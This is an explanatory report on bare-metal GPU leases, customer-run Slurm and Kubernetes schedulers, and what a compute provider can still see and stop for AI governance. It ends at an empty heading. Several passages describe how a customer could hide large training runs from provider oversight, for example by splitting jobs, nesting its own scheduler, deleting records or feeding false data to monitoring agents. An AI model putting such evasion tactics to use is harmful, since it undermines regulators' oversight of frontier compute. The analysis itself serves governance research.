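# Bare-metal GPU leases and customer-run schedulers: what a compute provider can still see and stop

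## What is a bare-metal GPU lease, and who controls each layer?

A bare-metal GPU lease is the rental of whole physical servers on which the customer installs and runs all the software. The servers contain graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to build and run AI models. The owner, or compute provider, houses the servers, powers them and links them into a cluster, while the customer decides what to run on them. A virtual machine, the more familiar cloud product, is a portion of a server that the provider's own software allocates and supervises.

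Developers use such clusters for training, the long computation in which a model learns from a large dataset, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. At the largest scale, both need so much hardware that few firms can provide it. Many proposals for governing AI would therefore have these providers keep records of their customers, check what those customers run and stop them if necessary. How much of this a provider can do depends on which layers of the machine it still controls during the lease.

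### From the building to the training code

The building, its power supply and its cooling form the bottom layer. The next layer is the servers, each with ordinary processors (CPUs), storage and several GPUs.

Every server's board also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administrators reach over a network. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) describes it as a component that runs independently of the server's operating system and keeps working after the server has shut down. Whoever controls the BMC can therefore act on the server without going through its operating system. An administrator can use it to monitor the hardware's sensors, read logs and switch the server off and on, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*. The NSA warned that an intruder who takes over a BMC can also disable the security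 checks a server makes at start-up and tamper with data on its disks.

Traffic leaves the server through a network card. Some cards are data processing units (DPUs), which have their own processor cores, so the provider can run software on the card while the customer runs the server. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, part of the manual for its BlueField cards, shows that a provider can own such a card without controlling it. In NIC mode, the newer cards' extra cores are idle and the card is a plain adapter. In DPU mode, a virtual switch on the card controls all the server's traffic, and the server has no network access until that switch has loaded its rules. The server's administrator can still turn the card back into a plain adapter with one command and a restart, unless the operator has locked that option. Zero Trust mode, a stricter variant, gives the data-centre operator sole control of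 the card. On a bare-metal lease the customer is the server's administrator, so a provider that wants secure control of the card has to choose Zero Trust mode.

The fabric is the high-speed network that connects the servers so that thousands of GPUs can work on one computation. Oracle's *Deploy a Bare Metal GPU Cluster for AI Workloads* describes a fabric that lets a server reach GPU memory in another server without involving the CPU, with a delay under 10 microseconds. It connects up to 4,096 bare-metal servers of eight GPUs each, or 32,768 GPUs. Whoever controls the fabric can also decide which machines can reach each other. On InfiniBand, a common type of fabric, a central program called the subnet manager administers partition keys, and a port accepts a packet only if the packet's key matches an entry in the port's table.

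Providers do not always use that control well. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) rented supposedly isolated clusters of two or four servers for *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, their survey of GPU clouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis. At many providers, they could see far more machines than the ones they had rented, because someone had set the keys wrongly or not at all.

A bare-metal lease removes the hypervisor, the provider-run software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. A hypervisor runs beneath the customer's operating system and gives the provider a way to measure and control the server from inside it.

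The operating system sits above it, with the drivers that make the GPUs usable. The scheduler comes next. It is usually Slurm or Kubernetes, and it decides which job runs on which machines, when and for how long. The training code and its data sit on top.

Technicians bring up a new rack in the same order as the stack. For NVIDIA's GB200 racks, which wire 72 GPUs together as a unit, Nanos and colleagues list ten steps. Power comes early. Technicians then contact the management controllers on 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, match the firmware (the low-level software built into each component), and tune the links inside the rack. They install an operating system only at the seventh step. The process can take from nine hours to several days. A bare-metal customer takes over at about the seventh step, after the provider has done a good deal of work that it could do again.

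### Five ways to divide the stack

The table shows who usually controls each layer. In the first three arrangements, the provider owns the machines. In colocation, the customer places its own servers in someone else's building, and in the last arrangement, the developer owns everything.

| Layer | Virtual machines | Provider-managed Kubernetes or Slurm | Bare-metal lease | Colocation | Developer's own cluster |
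|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling | Provider | Provider | Provider | Landlord | Developer |
| Servers and GPUs | Provider | Provider | Provider owns them; customer has sole use | Customer | Developer |
| Management controller | Provider | Provider | Usually provider | Customer | Developer |
| Network card or DPU | Provider | Provider | Provider, if it locks the customer out | Customer | Developer |
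| Fabric | Provider | Provider | Provider | Customer | Developer |
| Hypervisor | Provider | Provider, or none | None, unless the customer adds one | Customer, or none | Developer, or none |
| Operating system and drivers | Customer, inside the virtual machine | Provider, or shared | Customer | Customer | Developer |
| Scheduler | Customer | Provider runs the core; customer sets queues | Customer | Customer | Developer |
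| Training code and data | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Developer |

Services sold as "bare metal" can fall in different columns. CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud, runs its managed Kubernetes service on bare metal, with DPUs doing the networking and security work that a hypervisor might otherwise do. The service belongs in the second column because CoreWeave owns the operating-system image and the GPU and network drivers, while the customer defines its own queues and quotas. Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides its managed Kubernetes service similarly. Crusoe runs the hardware and the control plane (the software an operator uses to allot, configure, start and stop machines), the customer runs its workloads, and the two share the layers between. "Dedicated cluster" is an even looser term, meaning that one customer has a group of linked servers to itself, whatever the software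 arrangement.

Oracle's bare-metal servers fit the third column exactly. Oracle installs no software of its own on them, neither a hypervisor nor a management agent, and customers can bring their own operating systems and hypervisors. Oracle isolates and virtualises the network with a custom network card that customers cannot access, and it wipes and reinstalls the server's firmware whenever a new customer takes over. A provider that must take its machines back at the end of a lease has good reason to keep some means of access outside the customer's control, and the management controller is the obvious one. A customer that rents a whole hall of servers might negotiate for control of the management controller too, which would bring the lease close to colocation.

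In colocation, the landlord controls little beyond the power and the building. Nanos and colleagues describe former bitcoin miners who rent powered space to AI laboratories, and note that these tenants can lock the landlord out of its own facility. Other miners buy the GPUs themselves and lease them wholesale as bare metal. One of them, IREN, has a 200-megawatt deal of this kind with Microsoft at its site in Childress, Texas. Microsoft is also a compute provider, so a developer that rented those machines from it would have two providers beneath it, with IREN holding the hardware and Microsoft controlling some or all of the software.

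### Why large customers take bare metal

Sellers of bare metal put speed first. Voltage Park's *Direct Bare Metal Access*, a sales page, offers training and inference with "no virtualization overhead", and Oracle makes the same argument, which is weaker than it used to be. Nanos and colleagues found that virtual machines from one provider, Nebius, performed in the same class as bare metal, in their own tests and according to users, though those from a second provider, Crusoe, did not yet do so. They conclude that the choice now depends less on performance than on the provider's design philosophy. Virtual machine providers also claim an advantage in startup time, since a virtual machine can start in seconds while a physical server takes minutes or hours.

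Secrecy seems the better reason to lease bare metal. A laboratory's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and training methods are worth stealing, and any provider software on the server gives attackers another way to reach them. Oracle's *Deploy High-Performance GPU computing for Government AI Workloads* promotes private bare-metal clusters by emphasising that the customer controls the software versions, administrative access and encryption keys. Other tenants are also a risk. In 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw that let a user break out of a container, the package in which cloud customers often run their programs, and take over the host server. Nanos and colleagues built the exploit into their own containers and showed that it worked at more than a dozen providers that had not installed the fix. A customer that leases the whole server shares it with no other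 tenants who could exploit such a flaw.

Either the customer or the provider can supply the scheduler and other tools for running the cluster. Voltage Park invites customers to bring their own "orchestrator", meaning scheduler. *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how Imbue, a small AI company, set up its own cluster with Voltage Park's help, installing the operating system and writing scripts that kept the machines healthy and recovered from errors during training. The tools some providers supply can be poor. Five providers gave Nanos and colleagues a Slurm cluster on which they could log in and list the machines but do almost nothing else, because the login environment had no text editor, no Python and no permission to install either.

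These are ordinary commercial motives, and none involves a wish to escape oversight. The provider sees less as a by-product, and a rule against bare metal would affect all of these customers.

### What governance proposals ask of the provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) describes four roles that a compute provider could play between AI developers and the state. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft by guarding the premises, infrastructure and network. As a record keeper, it stores information on who used how much hardware, and it already collects most of this information for billing. As a verifier, it actively checks who the customer is, whether the work is training or inference, and how much computing the work has used. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off access.

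Heim and colleagues rated closing a customer's account as highly feasible because the provider controls its hardware both physically and through software. When they wrote, a provider could not block a particular model or check which dataset had been used in a training run without seeing the customer's code or data.

In their appendix on data-centre technology, they concede a point that affects all four roles. When one customer has a server to itself, the provider can either run a hypervisor beneath the customer's software or hand over a bare-metal machine. With bare metal, "the customer is responsible for all software", though the provider still controls the network. This case matters because the same passage takes the workloads of interest to be large AI jobs on single-tenant infrastructure. Such a tenant may still choose a managed service, but it is the kind of customer that providers sell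 bare metal to.

The concession weakens verification more than record-keeping or enforcement, because the provider still has invoices and can still close an account from the layers it controls. Heim and colleagues expected precise measurements of computing to come from the server itself, "perhaps from a hypervisor or other privileged software". The provider has no such software on a bare-metal server, though they also name cruder measurements that don't require that access. They also count developers that run their own data centres as "compute providers". In that case the provider and the developer it checks are the same firm and have a motive to collude, so they suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by the regulator.

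What a verifier would have to check is often a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a legal duty applies. The best-known example is the line of 10^26 FLOP in US Executive Order 14110, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single calculation such as a multiplication. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that line; President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The total for a run is a product of four numbers:

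operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Heim and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. That implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip; a higher peak would proportionally reduce the number of chips needed. On the same assumptions, a cluster of 32,768 H100s, the largest size in Oracle's bare-metal design, would pass the 10^26 threshold in about 165 days.

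The order also required anyone who owned or was developing a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second, to report its existence and location. A provider can tell from its inventory whether a cluster meets this threshold, whatever software the customer has installed. The 10^26 threshold was harder to check from outside because it applied to a single training run. Multiplying a cluster's maximum speed by the length of the lease gives only an upper limit on the total computation. Even if that limit exceeds 10^26, the cluster may have done one large run, or twenty small ones and a lot of inference. The scheduler's job list would distinguish these cases, but the customer controls the scheduler on a bare-metal lease.

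## What is lost when the customer runs the scheduler?

Researchers in one organisation compete for the same GPUs, and a scheduler determines whose work runs first. To do this, it needs each user's identity, the number of machines they want and how long they want them for. A regulator would want the same information about a large training run. Whoever administers the scheduler gets this information routinely.

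### One job, from request to record

Slurm is the natural example here. According to NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm*, it schedules the work on more than 65% of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

Suppose a researcher wants 2,000 servers of eight GPUs each for 30 days. She submits a script that starts the training program. According to the *Job Launch Design Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops the scheduler Slurm, the request goes to a central controller with her user ID, and only that ID can launch further work inside the job. The administrator therefore knows at least her login name.

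Before the job joins the queue, the controller runs any submission plugins the administrator has installed. These small programs can read the request, the user's ID and, for jobs submitted as a script, the script itself. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* lets them log, change or reject the request. One plugin that comes with Slurm rejects jobs that have no time limit, and a sample script rejects jobs that don't state how many servers they need. An administrator could just as easily require a stated purpose, or reject every request above a certain size until someone has approved it.

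Slurm then checks the request against the user's limits. The administrator can attach these to an "association", which SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* defines as a combination of cluster, account and user. One kind of limit caps the total machine time an account may use, and it could serve as a compute threshold. Under Heim and colleagues' assumptions for H100 chips, 10^26 operations take 5.4 million GPU-days, so an administrator could set the account's cap at about 7.8 billion GPU-minutes.

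Slurm can apply such a ceiling in two ways. Under ordinary enforcement, it starts jobs while the account is below its limit and kills them once the account reaches it. Under the "safe" option, it starts a job only if the account has enough left for the job to finish, and it doesn't kill a running job over a limit, even one the administrator has since lowered. A regulator that wanted to lower a ceiling during a run would need ordinary enforcement.

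If the researcher's job has the highest priority and the machines are free, it starts at once. Otherwise the controller confirms that the cluster could eventually run it and puts it in the queue. The administrator can see a large run in the queue before it starts, and can delay it instead of refusing it. Where the administrator allows preemption, Slurm can also interrupt lower-priority jobs to make room.

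AI laboratories use job priorities heavily. *CoreWeave*, a review of the company by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, describes a big pretraining job (the long first stage of training) running at top priority, with spare servers on hand in case of failures. Smaller experiments, which Slurm may interrupt, fill the remaining machines. According to the review, frontier laboratories, the developers of the most capable models, keep a huge backlog of these experiments, which try out different learning rates and data mixtures. One cluster may therefore run a great many jobs at once, and the scheduler's placement list shows which servers are assigned to each job.

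Once Slurm has chosen the servers, it issues a signed credential that names them. A program on each server checks that the job is still live and starts the researcher's processes under her user ID. The central controller takes no direct part in this step, so a running job can continue without the controller. O'Connor (2026) notes in *Slurm on Crusoe Managed Kubernetes* that running jobs continue when the controller fails, but nobody can submit new ones until it restarts. Switching off the scheduler would therefore block the next training run but not stop the current one.

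To stop the current run, the administrator has to cancel it. The controller then sends a termination request to every server in the job. Each server signals the job's processes to exit, waits for a set interval, and kills any that remain. Other jobs on the cluster continue. A party that controls only whole servers can't stop a job this precisely unless it knows which servers the job occupies.

After a job runs, Slurm can keep a record of its name, user, servers, start and end times and exit status, with a separate entry for each step of the job. It can also store the job's script. The root user, who has full administrative rights, sees everyone's records, while ordinary users get a restricted view, according to ManKier's copy of the manual page for *sacct*, Slurm's reporting command.

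The researcher's record would show 16,000 GPUs in use for 30 days. The number of chips and the time are two of the four numbers needed to estimate the computation. With the speeds Heim and colleagues assumed, the total comes to about 9 × 10^24 operations, a little under a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. The share of peak speed the job achieved is harder to know, but the scheduler helps with that too. NVIDIA describes a set-up in which scripts at the start and end of each job label the GPU measurements with the job's number, so an administrator can see how hard the chips worked on that job.

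Kubernetes does much the same job with different components. A user sends a job description to the API server, the program through which all changes to the cluster pass. Access rules determine whether that user may create jobs, and admission webhooks can alter or refuse the request, as Slurm's plugins do. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recommends a separate tool called Kueue for queues and quotas. Training also needs gang scheduling, which means starting all the parts of a job together or none of them. The default Kubernetes scheduler lacked this when Nanos and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, and an add-on called Volcano supplied it. To record who used what, administrators export audit logs and attach a metering tool that turns GPU-seconds into a bill for each team.

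### How far the records can be trusted

A single training run, as a regulator would define it, can appear in Slurm as hundreds of jobs. Hardware fails often in large training runs. Nanos and colleagues report that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. After an interruption, the developer restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. If each restart is submitted as a new job, someone has to link the jobs by user, name or checkpoint before comparing their total with a legal threshold.

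A user can also hold one large allocation and run several unrelated programs inside it. Slurm records a separate step for each program the user starts with Slurm's launch command, but it adds no entries for processes that a program spawns itself. The job's name is whatever the user typed. An honest laboratory's records would still be very informative, because its researchers need sensible names and accurate limits to get their work done. But a laboratory that wanted to hide a large run would have little trouble making it look like several smaller ones.

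The administrator also decides how much job history is kept. Slurm keeps no accounting data unless someone configures it to, and SchedMD documents a setting that enforces limits without storing any job information. Another setting deletes records automatically, for example after twelve months, with the option of archiving them first. Sites have ordinary reasons to delete records, since the database otherwise grows until it is hard to manage. But if a contract obliged a bare-metal customer to hand over its job records, the provider would receive only what the customer had chosen to record and keep.

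### The same job on a bare-metal lease

Now suppose the researcher's employer leases 4,000 bare-metal servers and runs Slurm itself. Her job uses half of them, and experiments and inference use the rest. The provider has some information at most of the steps, but only about the lease or the hardware.

| Step | What the provider has left |
|---|---|
| Submission | The name of the company that signed the lease |
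| Admission check | A check on that company before the lease begins |
| Limits | The number of servers in the lease |
| Queue | Nothing |
| Placement | A list of the servers it has let and how they connect |
| Running | Measurements from the hardware and the network |
| Cancellation | Power to cut off servers, without a list of the jobs on them |
| Record | Invoices and the dates of the lease |

A provider that has leased 4,000 servers to a customer does not know that 2,000 of them are working on one model. If the customer moves another 1,000 from inference to training next week, neither the lease nor the invoice changes. The provider might be able to infer the move from measurements of power and network traffic, but the scheduler's administrator can look it up directly.

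The most serious loss is probably the provider's chance to review a very large run before it starts. When the provider runs the scheduler, it receives each job request before the computation starts, so it could enforce a rule requiring approval for very large runs. On a bare-metal lease, the provider can notice such a run only after it has begun.

The provider also loses the ability to tell which person or group asked for a job. Checks on a cloud customer identify the company, which is enough in the simplest case. But Nanos and colleagues point out that even a tenant that leases an entire data centre as bare metal has a changing set of interns, consultants, partner firms and academic collaborators on its machines, and wants to keep them apart. The tenant's scheduler and access system can distinguish these users, but the provider's customer file names only the tenant. If the tenant gave an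 outside group a login and a share of the GPUs, the lease records would not show it.

### When the provider hosts Slurm

There is now a large middle ground between full management and bare metal, in which the provider sets up Slurm on top of Kubernetes. Each part of Slurm, from the controller to the program on every server, runs in a pod, the package in which Kubernetes starts and restarts software. Kubernetes handles failures and upgrades, and researchers use the Slurm commands they already know. In most of these products, the customer still controls the scheduler, even though the provider maintains it.

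CoreWeave is the best documented case. Nanos and colleagues list three CoreWeave offers: managed Slurm on Kubernetes (called SUNK), managed Kubernetes alone, and bare metal with no managed scheduler. The company has retired an older service that ran Slurm directly on bare metal and now steers new Slurm customers to SUNK.

SUNK comes in two modes. CoreWeave's *About SUNK Self-Service* describes the one in which the customer writes a short specification of the cluster it wants, and CoreWeave's software installs and upgrades everything from outside the customer's cluster. Slurm's controller and database run inside that cluster. The customer decides who gets an account, how to divide the machines into groups and which jobs take priority. The customer is also responsible for monitoring data on individual jobs, while CoreWeave's software produces status reports on the health of the cluster as a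 whole.

In the other mode, SUNK Standard, the customer installs Slurm, sets every configuration value and decides when to upgrade. This is the only mode in which CoreWeave lets customers add their own plugin scripts in Lua, the language administrators usually use to write admission checks. The customer can also keep the job database on its own server, an option listed in CoreWeave's *Slurm parameters*. For governance purposes, SUNK Standard is close to a bare-metal lease, although CoreWeave still runs the Kubernetes layer beneath it when the cluster is in CoreWeave's cloud.

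CoreWeave seems technically well placed to read the job records in Self-Service mode, since its software creates the database and maintains the controller. But it has committed to access customers' stored data only as far as critical operations require, and Nanos and colleagues report that privileged access to its production systems involves customer approval and a log of every keystroke. A provider would probably need a contract term that permits it to inspect job lists on a regulator's behalf.

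Some work can also bypass Slurm. Nanos and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, described SUNK's controller as aware of every workload on the cluster. But according to CoreWeave's documentation, Slurm accounts only for Kubernetes pods that name SUNK's own scheduler, not for those placed by the default Kubernetes scheduler. CoreWeave runs that default scheduler as part of its managed Kubernetes service, so those pods would still be on a list that CoreWeave maintains.

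Crusoe keeps more control over the configuration. O'Connor, an engineering manager there, describes management software that runs in Crusoe's control plane, isolated from customers' work. Customers change their Slurm cluster by editing specifications that this software reads, and they do not edit Slurm's main configuration file. But the user directory is on the customer's side, and the customer's administrators create the accounts.

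When O'Connor wrote in March 2026, job accounting was still on Crusoe's list of ideas to explore. He suggested that it could feed Crusoe's billing or help research groups share a cluster fairly. A provider can evidently host a customer's scheduler without building job records into its service. If Crusoe adds them, billing will give it a commercial reason to look at them, which most governance proposals don't offer. Customers could still avoid these records by running their own schedulers on Crusoe's managed Kubernetes service, which Crusoe allows.

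Crusoe built its product on Slinky, an open-source toolkit for running Slurm on Kubernetes from SchedMD, which NVIDIA now owns. Whoever installs Slinky or receives the administrator credentials controls it, so that can be the provider or the customer. Verda's *Slinky (Slurm on Kubernetes)* describes a hosted version that includes an administrator login and the standard tool for controlling Kubernetes. Nebius has its own toolkit, Soperator, and gives customers access to the underlying Kubernetes cluster. According to Nanos and colleagues, some customers rewrite Soperator's user management and the scripts that run before and after each job.

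A customer can control the admission check without controlling the rest of the scheduler. In the Slurm service of TensorWave, a GPU cloud, the script that accepts or rejects jobs is in a customer directory and the customer can edit it, according to the manual's *Job submission Lua plugin* section. The customer could therefore remove any rule the provider put in the script.

A customer could also keep the hosted scheduler but make its records uninformative by submitting one job that occupies every server for the length of the lease, then running its own scheduler inside that job. The provider's Slurm would list only one user and one very long job, which is roughly what the invoice already shows. No provider described here claims to prevent this. An ordinary customer has little reason to do it, but it would matter if regulators began to rely on hosted job records.

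### How common customer-run scheduling is

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of frontier laboratories, or of their computing, that uses each arrangement. The available evidence is mostly about which software people use, and much less about who administers it. CNCF observed in August 2026 that training customers usually work in Slurm. NVIDIA's TOP500 figure covers a list full of government and university machines, so it does not measure market share among AI laboratories.

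First-hand accounts show that developers of different sizes run their own schedulers, including Imbue, a small company that set up its cluster with Voltage Park's help, and NVIDIA, which trains language models as well as selling chips. NVIDIA uses Slinky, which runs Slurm on Kubernetes, for large-scale training and inference every day on several of its own clusters, some with more than 8,000 GPUs. Its platform teams can see the state of every Slurm server through their Kubernetes tools, and they update the software while training continues. An outside compute provider would have no part in this. NVIDIA is promoting its own product in this account, but it has no obvious reason to misstate who operates it.

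The evidence on rented clusters is thinner for the frontier laboratories. Nanos and colleagues give only a second-hand account of the laboratories' job priorities and name none of them. The account appears in a passage on SUNK, which suggests but does not state that some of the laboratories use CoreWeave's managed product. In the same review, Nanos and colleagues put OpenAI's 2025 commitments to CoreWeave at $22.4 billion, for capacity aimed at training, but do not specify which of the three offers OpenAI took.

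The largest developers may be the most likely to run their own schedulers. They have the engineers for it, and the most to lose if a provider's staff can read their job lists, since the names and sizes of experiments reveal a good deal about a laboratory's research. But some of them may prefer a managed cluster. CoreWeave charges roughly 10 to 15% more per GPU-hour than its direct competitors for managed Slurm or Kubernetes clusters, and customers with more than 10,000 GPUs have reason to pay for good monitoring because interruptions cost them so much.

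Sales figures for the managed products would not settle the question either, because CoreWeave has licensed SUNK to customers who run it on clusters outside CoreWeave and operate Slurm themselves.

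## What can the provider still observe?

A provider without a job list still needs measurements to bill for its machines, cool them and replace broken parts. How useful these measurements are for oversight depends on where the provider takes them. An electricity meter or a network switch works the same way whatever software the customer has installed, but a measurement from inside the operating system is only as reliable as that system, which a bare-metal customer can change at will.

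In their 2024 inventory of what a provider can observe about a workload, Heim and colleagues marked two items as difficult to collect on bare metal: how busy a GPU's cores and memory are, and a set of counters that record operations at each numerical precision. Both normally come from software on the server. Most of the other items were already collected by at least some providers.

| Channel | What it reveals | Can the customer change or stop it? | Do providers collect it? |
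|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and billing | Who leased which chips, and for how long | Only by hiding its identity or splitting the lease | Yes |
| Management controller | Power, temperature and faults, sometimes for each GPU | It can change the load but, if locked out, not the readings | Some do |
| Rack power | Total electricity use | It can change the load, not the meter | Yes |
| Fabric counters | Which servers exchange data, how much and when | It can change the traffic, at a cost in speed | Some do |
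| Internet traffic | Volume, timing and destination | It can pad, encrypt or redirect traffic | Yes, and some bill for it |
| Provider-run storage | Volume and timing of reads and writes | It can encrypt data or store it elsewhere | Volume at least, for billing |
| Repair tickets | Which parts failed, sometimes with logs | It can edit or withhold logs | Yes, in the course of repairs |
| Installed monitoring software | GPU and memory use in detail | It can stop or falsify the reports | Only where the customer agrees |

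### What a bill can establish

Customers can do very little to falsify a billing record, because the provider knows which machines it handed over and when it got them back. The provider can use the record for compute accounting, or estimating how many operations a customer has used. Heim and colleagues call the estimate "theoretical" if it is based on the hardware and the length of the lease, and "empirical" if it is based on measurements of the hardware in use.

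Suppose a developer leases 100,000 H100s for 90 days. An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. The theoretical ceiling is therefore:

100,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^26 operations

Large jobs never reach the peak. At 40% of it, the total is 3.1 × 10^26. (With this peak speed, about 38,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation, well below the 60,000 that Heim and colleagues estimated.)

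A developer could use all of that compute to train one model, which would put the run at three times the 10^26 threshold, or to train four models with 7.7 × 10^25 operations each, none of which would reach the threshold. The bill is the same either way. It is also the same whether the four runs each use 25,000 GPUs for the full 90 days or take turns on the whole cluster for 22.5 days each.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could declare how it divided its computing, for example among several smaller models, and that the provider could check the declaration against actual use. In the example, this check would not work if the provider had only the bill, because a false declaration of four runs would match the invoice as well as a true one.

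A bill is much more useful for ruling out a run above the threshold than for detecting one. A customer who leases 10,000 H100s for 90 days cannot do more than 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic on them, so the provider can rule out such a run on those machines without looking further. Few customers of any one provider lease enough hardware to need a closer look.

Even the ceiling depends on the numerical precision assumed for the customer's software. H100s work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would raise the ceiling in the example to about 1.5 × 10^27. Precision counters would show which figure applies, but they are hard to read on bare metal. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also points out that there is no agreed method for deciding what belongs in the total. With complete records, the total could still differ depending on whether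 the developer includes, for example, failed runs or the computing it used to generate training data.

### Power and the management controller

The management controller lets a provider measure a server without the customer's help. Most current controllers support Redfish, a standard interface for querying and configuring hardware over a network. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes power-management software that uses Redfish on H100 systems and several later generations. The software reads power consumption, collects "performance telemetry" and can set power limits for individual GPUs. Lenovo's *GET*, a page from a server manual, documents a request to the controller that returns the wattage of a single GPU. Neither method needs a program in the customer's operating system.

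The provider also has to keep the customer away from the controller. NVIDIA now builds this into its software for companies that lease out bare metal, which blocks tenants from the management interfaces and cleans each machine between tenants. The software's *Overview* lists among its principles that the machine is untrustworthy and that the provider imposes no operating-system requirements on it. A provider that follows this design keeps the controller and does not rely on the customer's software, but not every lease will follow NVIDIA's design.

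These tools weaken the 2024 judgement about bare metal, though it is hard to say by how much. Power readings for each GPU are available from outside the operating system, but "performance telemetry" could mean anything from clock speeds to core activity. If a server's controller reports core activity, one of the two items that Heim and colleagues marked as difficult would become fairly easy.

A GPU draws far more electricity when it is working than when it is idle, so a provider can use power readings to find machines that stood idle and lower its estimate of the operations performed. It can't convert watts directly into operations, because moving data also takes energy and consumption does not rise in proportion to the work done. Heim and colleagues think calibrating the readings for each type of chip could improve the estimate.

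In the 100,000-GPU example, total power use would do little to help the provider tell one run from four, because both keep the whole cluster busy. Power readings from individual servers might help more. The GPUs in a large training job repeatedly compute and then wait for one another, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. Four simultaneous runs could show up as four groups of servers, each with its own rhythm. Four successive runs would be harder to detect, because the change from one model to the next would look like a restart after a failure, and a large cluster has hundreds of those in 90 days.

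Rack meters give a coarser version of the same information, and even a colocation landlord usually has them because operators need the figures to run the building. Heim and colleagues note that EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use and their incoming and outgoing data traffic. These reports cover a whole site, so they reveal little about any one tenant.

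A customer could flatten or distort its power use by running pointless calculations or slowing its chips. Heim and colleagues expect this to be possible but expensive. Even a modest loss of efficiency wastes a lot of money on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

### Network and storage

Fabric counters are probably the best outside evidence of how a customer has divided a cluster. All the servers in a training run have to exchange updates with one another, but separate runs don't need to exchange anything. If the developer in the example trains four models side by side, most of the traffic should stay within four groups of 25,000 GPUs. Heim and colleagues list the amount, source, destination and timing of traffic as signs that servers are cooperating on a job, and the provider gets these from its own switches. This method also fails when runs take turns on the whole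 cluster, because each run uses every server.

A provider normally cannot count the traffic between GPUs inside an eight-GPU H100 server. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, the program that configures the links between those GPUs, normally runs in the server's operating system, which the bare-metal customer controls. In the newer GB200 racks, the GPU links pass through separate switch trays, and a provider that administers the trays could count the traffic. Whether the provider administers them probably varies by lease, since a customer that leases whole racks may want to manage the links itself.

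The provider can use DPUs that it has locked against the customer to observe traffic leaving the cluster. NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU* (July 2026) explains how to run a telemetry service on DPUs inside bare-metal servers. In this set-up the operator manages each card over a separate network, according to NVIDIA, so the customer has no ordinary way to turn the service off. The guide shows that a provider can do this, but it isn't evidence that most do.

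Traffic between a cluster and the internet is a useful clue to the type of work. Inference servers receive requests and return answers all day, while a conventional training run may exchange very little data with the internet. Providers already meter this traffic and sometimes charge for it. But a customer can send meaningless traffic to make training look like inference. The customer may not need to, because a large lease is often used for both, and the real inference traffic can hide a training run unless the provider examines each server separately.

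Storage traffic can give the provider a hint about a model's size. A training job saves checkpoints at intervals, and their size grows with the number of parameters in the model. If the customer writes them to provider-run storage, the provider would see regular bursts of roughly equal size. A change in that size might also reveal when one model replaced another, which the power and fabric readings can miss. The customer can avoid this by saving checkpoints to disks inside the leased servers, or by running its own storage system on some of those servers.

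### Repair tickets and installed software

When a GPU fails on a bare-metal lease, the provider may see a fault through the management controller, but the driver's logs are in the customer's operating system. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page gives commands that compile a bug report for a senior support technician or NVIDIA, list faulty sections of GPU memory, and show statistics for the programs running on the GPU.

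A careless customer could reveal more in a log sent with a support ticket than any meter would show, including the names of its programs, but customers can remove those details or send only the serial number and the error. Tickets are therefore an inconsistent source for oversight, although the provider can tell from their timing which machines the customer is using heavily enough to care about.

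The provider can observe the most when the customer agrees to install monitoring software. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes an agent, a small program on each enrolled machine that sends a description of the machine and a continuous stream of GPU measurements. Customers have a good reason to install such software, because a failing GPU can hold up thousands of others and the provider can use the data to replace it sooner.

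Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, part of the manual for a toolkit for running clusters, lists readings that come directly from the GPU driver, every ten seconds by default. It defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time in which at least one program was executing on the chip. A GPU can therefore score 100% while performing a small fraction of the operations it could. Using this figure as the "share of the peak achieved" in a compute estimate would make the total much too high.

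GPUs have precise counters, but some ways of reading them are impractical. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method that takes nine basic readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, without measurably slowing the job. The paper compares this with an earlier system that used a profiling tool to read detailed counters and added between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. At that rate, a one-day job would take between 13 and 54 days, which no customer would accept for continuous monitoring.

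A bare-metal customer can stop an agent, alter its output or replace it with a program that sends invented figures. The provider can catch the crudest attempts, such as when an agent stops reporting while its server continues to draw full power. The provider can also compare the agent's power readings with those from the management controller. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison on a small scale, checking the reported power of a desktop GPU against a smart plug on 49 workloads. The comparison would expose a false power figure, but not false figures for memory use or numerical precision that were consistent with the true power.

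Providers have commercial reasons to collect much of this. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six of them told Heim and colleagues that they often gathered cluster- and server-level data to understand their customers' work and improve their services. Heim and colleagues say that to use this data to check on customers for a government, providers would have to state in their terms of service what they collect and how they use it. They single out the operation counters because recording that much detail about an individual customer is unusual.

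### Encryption and confidential computing

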